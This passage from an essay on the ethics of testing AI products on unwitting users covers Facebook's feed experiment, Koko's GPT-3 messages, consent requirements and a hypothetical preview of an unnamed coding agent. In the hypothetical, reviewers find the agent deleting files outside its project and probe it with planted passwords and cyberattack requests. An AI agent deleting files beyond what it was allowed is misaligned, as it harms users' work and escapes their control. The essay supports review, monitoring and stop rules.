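In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) then asked 1,955 people to rate all three options. In four of five scenarios, the experiment scored lower on average than the policy each person liked less. Nearly a quarter of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy, which the dessert example can't explain. But while 44% ranked the experiment worst, 37% ranked it best.

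It is unclear how general the effect is. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* describes seven further studies by Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis, who changed the wording, the countries and the possible answers. Only their exact replication reproduced the original result. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) objected that researchers can learn little from such null results unless they examine each change separately, since some participants may have lost interest in the long descriptions.

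People's choices may also differ from their moral judgements. In *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025) asked Germans about a scheme to replace poor households' old refrigerators. Only 39% of one group thought a randomised trial was the morally best way to run it, but 72% of another group chose the trial when their choice could decide what happened to 200 real households. But the second group was choosing for others, and some of them could later earn money by using the results. The study doesn't show that they would have agreed to be in the trial themselves.

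Even if people are inconsistent, that excuses only anonymous tests in which both options would be acceptable if everyone got them openly. Two harmless chatbot variants on Arena meet this condition, so comparing them blind adds no new wrong. Invented rape survivors fail it, because r/changemyview would never accept them from all its members. Dietvorst and colleagues make a similar point about the dating site OkCupid, which lied to customers about how well they matched. People disliked the lie, and the company would have deserved the same criticism if it had told it to everyone. A small test of an unreviewed chatbot also fails the condition, since launching it to everyone without review would be wrong too.

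### Whether accepting terms of service amounts to consent

For a week in January 2012, Facebook left some emotional posts out of the news feeds of 689,003 people. Some users saw fewer posts with positive words, and others saw fewer with negative words. Each such post had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being left out whenever the user loaded the feed. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand words, and slightly more negative words.

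The experimenters, Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, wrote that everyone had accepted Facebook's Data Use Policy on joining, "constituting informed consent for this research". After the outcry, the journal's editor, Verma, accepted in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014) that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the federal research rules, but was concerned that it might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

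The policy in force that January listed uses such as keeping the site secure and measuring advertisements, but it didn't contain the word "research". Better drafting would hardly have helped, because people accept terms when they open an account, perhaps years before anyone designs the study. The terms therefore can't describe the study's purpose or risks, and people can refuse to take part only by leaving the service. Straub and Burton note that ethics boards rightly don't treat terms of service as consent to an experiment. Terms can still include a warning that the company tests its products, which is enough for a change of button colour.

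Facebook could easily have asked its users first. It could have announced a month of tests on the news feed and let people opt out with one click. The experiment had about 155,000 people in each group and needed only about 40,000 for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as its main ones, so it could have kept that chance even if nearly three-quarters had opted out. The people who stayed might have differed somewhat from those who left, but they still wouldn't have known which posts were missing.

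Koko, an online service where people give each other emotional support, told its users more. For a few days it let helpers draft replies with OpenAI's GPT-3 and edit, send or reject them. Helpers sent 30,000 of these messages, according to Gizmodo, and about 4,000 people received support this way. When co-founder Rob Morris described the experiment on Twitter in January 2023, many readers thought he meant that recipients hadn't known about the AI.

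According to Gizmodo Australia, Morris replied that Koko had explained it when people signed up and that each message included the words "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". A New Scientist article in the AI Incident Database reports that critics faulted Koko for not consulting an ethics board first, and that Morris considered the experiment exempt from informed consent. It also reports that most people who had used Koko's support were adolescents.

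Morris had also written that recipients rated the AI-assisted messages higher than human ones, but that once people learned AI had helped write them, "it didn't work". Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* quotes him calling simulated empathy "weird, empty". If every message was labelled from the start, it is odd that people learned of the AI's role only later. Perhaps many overlooked the label, or didn't take in what it meant while they were upset.

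Either way, they evidently cared that a machine had helped to write the messages, because the sympathy seemed worth less to them once they knew. People need to know a fact like that before they agree to the exchange, and a line in a sign-up process is a poor way to tell a distressed teenager. Koko's label was much better than Facebook's policy, but a tester should also check whether people understand the label.

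### Requirements for each kind of test

| Kind of test | What people should know or agree to | Who else must agree | Review before exposure | Disclosure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind comparison of chatbots | That unnamed models will answer, and what happens to the text | The platform | Safety review | Codename at once, developer when it launches or drops the model |
| New version in a known product | That it is experimental, with a way back to the old version | Nobody | Safety review of the whole product | Model's name by the launch |
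| Stealth preview | Data use, server location and the date when the developer will name itself | The platform, and the employer if the code is theirs | Safety review, including the tools the model can use | On the date announced |
| Hidden player in a game | Opting in to a period when opponents may be AIs | The game's operator | A light safety review, plus ethics review if players must trust each other | Which matches involved the AI |
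| Hidden speaker in a community | Opting in to conversations that may involve an AI | The community's moderators | Safety review, and ethics review with the power to refuse | To each person it talked to, and in public |

**Notice and refusal.** Notice can take the form of a friendly question. The NIH Collaboratory, a US programme on clinical trials, suggests telling patients that nobody knows which treatment is better and asking, "Would you be willing to help us find out?" Testers should ask a similar question where people will see it, and give the ordinary product to anyone who says no. On Arena, for example, people who pick a model by name should be able to keep their conversation out of battles.

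Even in a small group such as Cicero's league, a tester can ask players to consent to a whole season and reveal at the end which games included the AI. Researchers will object that notice makes some participants suspicious and others leave, so the results describe a narrower group. This objection is strongest for small groups.

**Community permission.** The CMV Mod Team asked the university to require researchers to get moderators' explicit permission before interacting with users. That rule would prevent some studies, including the Zurich one. Researchers can fairly object that it would also block studies of the forums that most need them, since moderators of a forum that organises harassment are unlikely to agree. An ethics board could grant exceptions in those cases and publish its reasons.

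Many products have no moderators to ask. For these, Straub and Burton suggest juries of randomly chosen, paid users who would discuss a proposed experiment, or a small pilot group who could say whether it feels intrusive. They admit that these methods take time and money and that some users won't take part. They want them to supplement formal review.

Whoever runs a test should keep only the text needed for what the test is meant to answer, delete it by a stated date, and ask users separately before training on it. Developers will resist these limits because data is what they get in return for free access. If they get less of it, they may offer shorter previews or none.

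Bystanders can't agree to a test they have never heard of, so the tester has to keep their details out. A user's warranty that everyone has consented doesn't do this. Coding tools could replace names, addresses and passwords before a file leaves the programmer's computer, but these filters miss some details and occasionally break the code. The tools' makers would have to build and maintain them, and would probably rather leave the job to the gateway, which can filter a file only after it has left the firm.

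The platform should know the developer's legal name, where its servers are and who is responsible for the test. Users should have one contact who can pass on their complaints. This puts little burden on the developer apart from the risk of a leak. Platforms may like it less, because knowing who is behind a test makes it harder for them to disclaim responsibility when something goes wrong.

**Safety review before exposure.** Someone with the authority to block the test should review the model in the form people will use. The review can be short for a Go program, but it should be longer for an agent that runs commands on people's computers, and specialists should review a model that might help someone build a weapon. The delay and expense of a review are hardest on small companies. Before the public uses a model, developers should at least fix the faults that an hour of testing would reveal,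 though some will object, as Microsoft's Yusuf Mehdi did, that no product can be perfected in a laboratory.

Tests need monitoring and a way to stop, because even well-intentioned ones can do harm. Straub and Burton describe a study in which researchers publicly corrected 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news. The users responded by spreading more partisan, toxic and low-quality content. The researchers could have limited the damage by starting with a small group and deciding beforehand what result would make them stop. Monitoring, however, requires somebody to look at conversations that the data rules are meant to protect. Software can check most of them and keep only those it flags for a person to read, but privacy advocates may still object.

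**The tester should set a date in advance for disclosing the model's name and all the results.** If the tester doesn't publish the name by then, the platform should. Developers will probably oppose this requirement most strongly, because they could no longer drop a weak model quietly or publish only their best score.

Some people oppose publication, including the r/changemyview moderators, who didn't want rule-breaking rewarded. But KevinMD argues that companies will stop publishing if only published experiments attract criticism, and Meyer and colleagues warn that officials who expect objections may run tests in secret. A fair compromise is to require testers to publish full results from every test, and to deny academic credit to researchers who ignored the consent rules.

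### A week with an unnamed coding agent

Suppose a company has built a coding agent that can open files and run commands. The company wants to know whether programmers like the agent when they don't know who made it, so it proposes offering the agent free for a week on a gateway such as OpenRouter, under the codename Heron.

Six weeks before the preview starts, the company sends the gateway a short proposal with the question it wants to answer, the reason a preview under its own name wouldn't answer it, and the data it needs. The company also gives its legal name, the country where its servers are, and the phone number of an engineer who can shut Heron down. The gateway checks the name against sanctions lists. A gateway employee with no part in promoting the preview takes responsibility for complaints.

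Reviewers from outside the launch team then spend two weeks using Heron in the same coding tools programmers will use. They plant a fake password and an invented customer file to see whether Heron copies them anywhere, and they ask it to help with a cyberattack. Suppose they find that it sometimes deletes files outside its project. The company confines Heron to one folder, and the reviewers test it again. It still occasionally deletes a file inside that folder, which is tolerable if users know about it.

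When a programmer first connects to Heron, a notice appears on the screen:

> Heron is an unreleased AI agent. The company that made it will identify itself on 14 March. The company will receive all files Heron opens, on servers in Singapore, and will delete them by 7 April without training on them. Heron sometimes deletes files in the folder you choose, so you should keep a copy. You may not use it on other people's personal details, or on your employer's code without permission. The gateway handles complaints and can stop the test.

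The notice leaves out the brand and little else.

| Fact | Can the tester hide it from users during the week? |
|---|---|
| The developer's name | Yes, if the gateway knows it |
| The model's real name and size | Yes |
| Which variant of Heron a user has | Yes |
| How Heron scores against rivals | Yes |
| That Heron is an AI and that this is a test | No |
| Who besides the developer receives the files | No |
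| Where the files go, and when the developer will delete them | No |
| Dangerous faults that the reviewers found | No |
| How to complain, and when the developer will name itself | No |

Naming the country where the servers are located will help some people guess the developer, which makes the test slightly less blind, but firms need this information to decide whether they may use Heron. The gateway keeps Heron off for business accounts until an administrator turns it on. A firm's lawyer who needs the developer's name can have it after signing a promise not to tell the programmers.

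A filter on each programmer's computer removes personal details before any file goes to the company. If the files contain 10,000 such details and the filter catches 95%, 500 still get through. Users can therefore report a file and have it deleted at once, without waiting for April.

The company and the gateway also agree when to stop the test. Suppose ordinary coding agents delete a file without permission in one session out of 10,000, and Heron runs 15,000 sessions on its first day. At the ordinary rate, there would be one or two such deletions. If they agree to stop at five, the test has about a 2% chance of being stopped that day if Heron is no worse than ordinary agents, and an 87% chance if it is five times worse. Users might not report the deletions, so the coding tool counts them automatically, without recording what was in the files. Either the company or the gateway can stop the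 test without the other's agreement.

After seven days, the gateway closes access and doesn't move anyone to a paid model. On 14 March the company names itself, or the gateway names it. Everyone who used Heron gets a message that explains who made it, why the company withheld its name, which variant they had and what went wrong during the week. It also tells them how to have their files deleted early. If a shop finds that a customer's email was shared by mistake, it can now tell that customer which company received it. Within two months, the company publishes the ratings for every variant and the number of unwanted deletions, even if it has abandoned Heron by then.

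The company has spent several extra weeks and can no longer keep a poor result private. In return, it has the week of judgements it wanted, from programmers who mostly didn't know whose model they were judging.

Suppose the company also wanted Heron to answer questions on a programmers' forum from an account that looked human. The gateway's approval would be almost irrelevant. The company would need permission from the forum's moderators, agreement from the members whose questions Heron might answer, and review by an ethics board that could reject the test. Heron couldn't invent work experience, such as 20 years at a bank. When the week was over, the company would have to label every answer Heron had written, because people would keep finding them through search engines long after the members had been debriefed.
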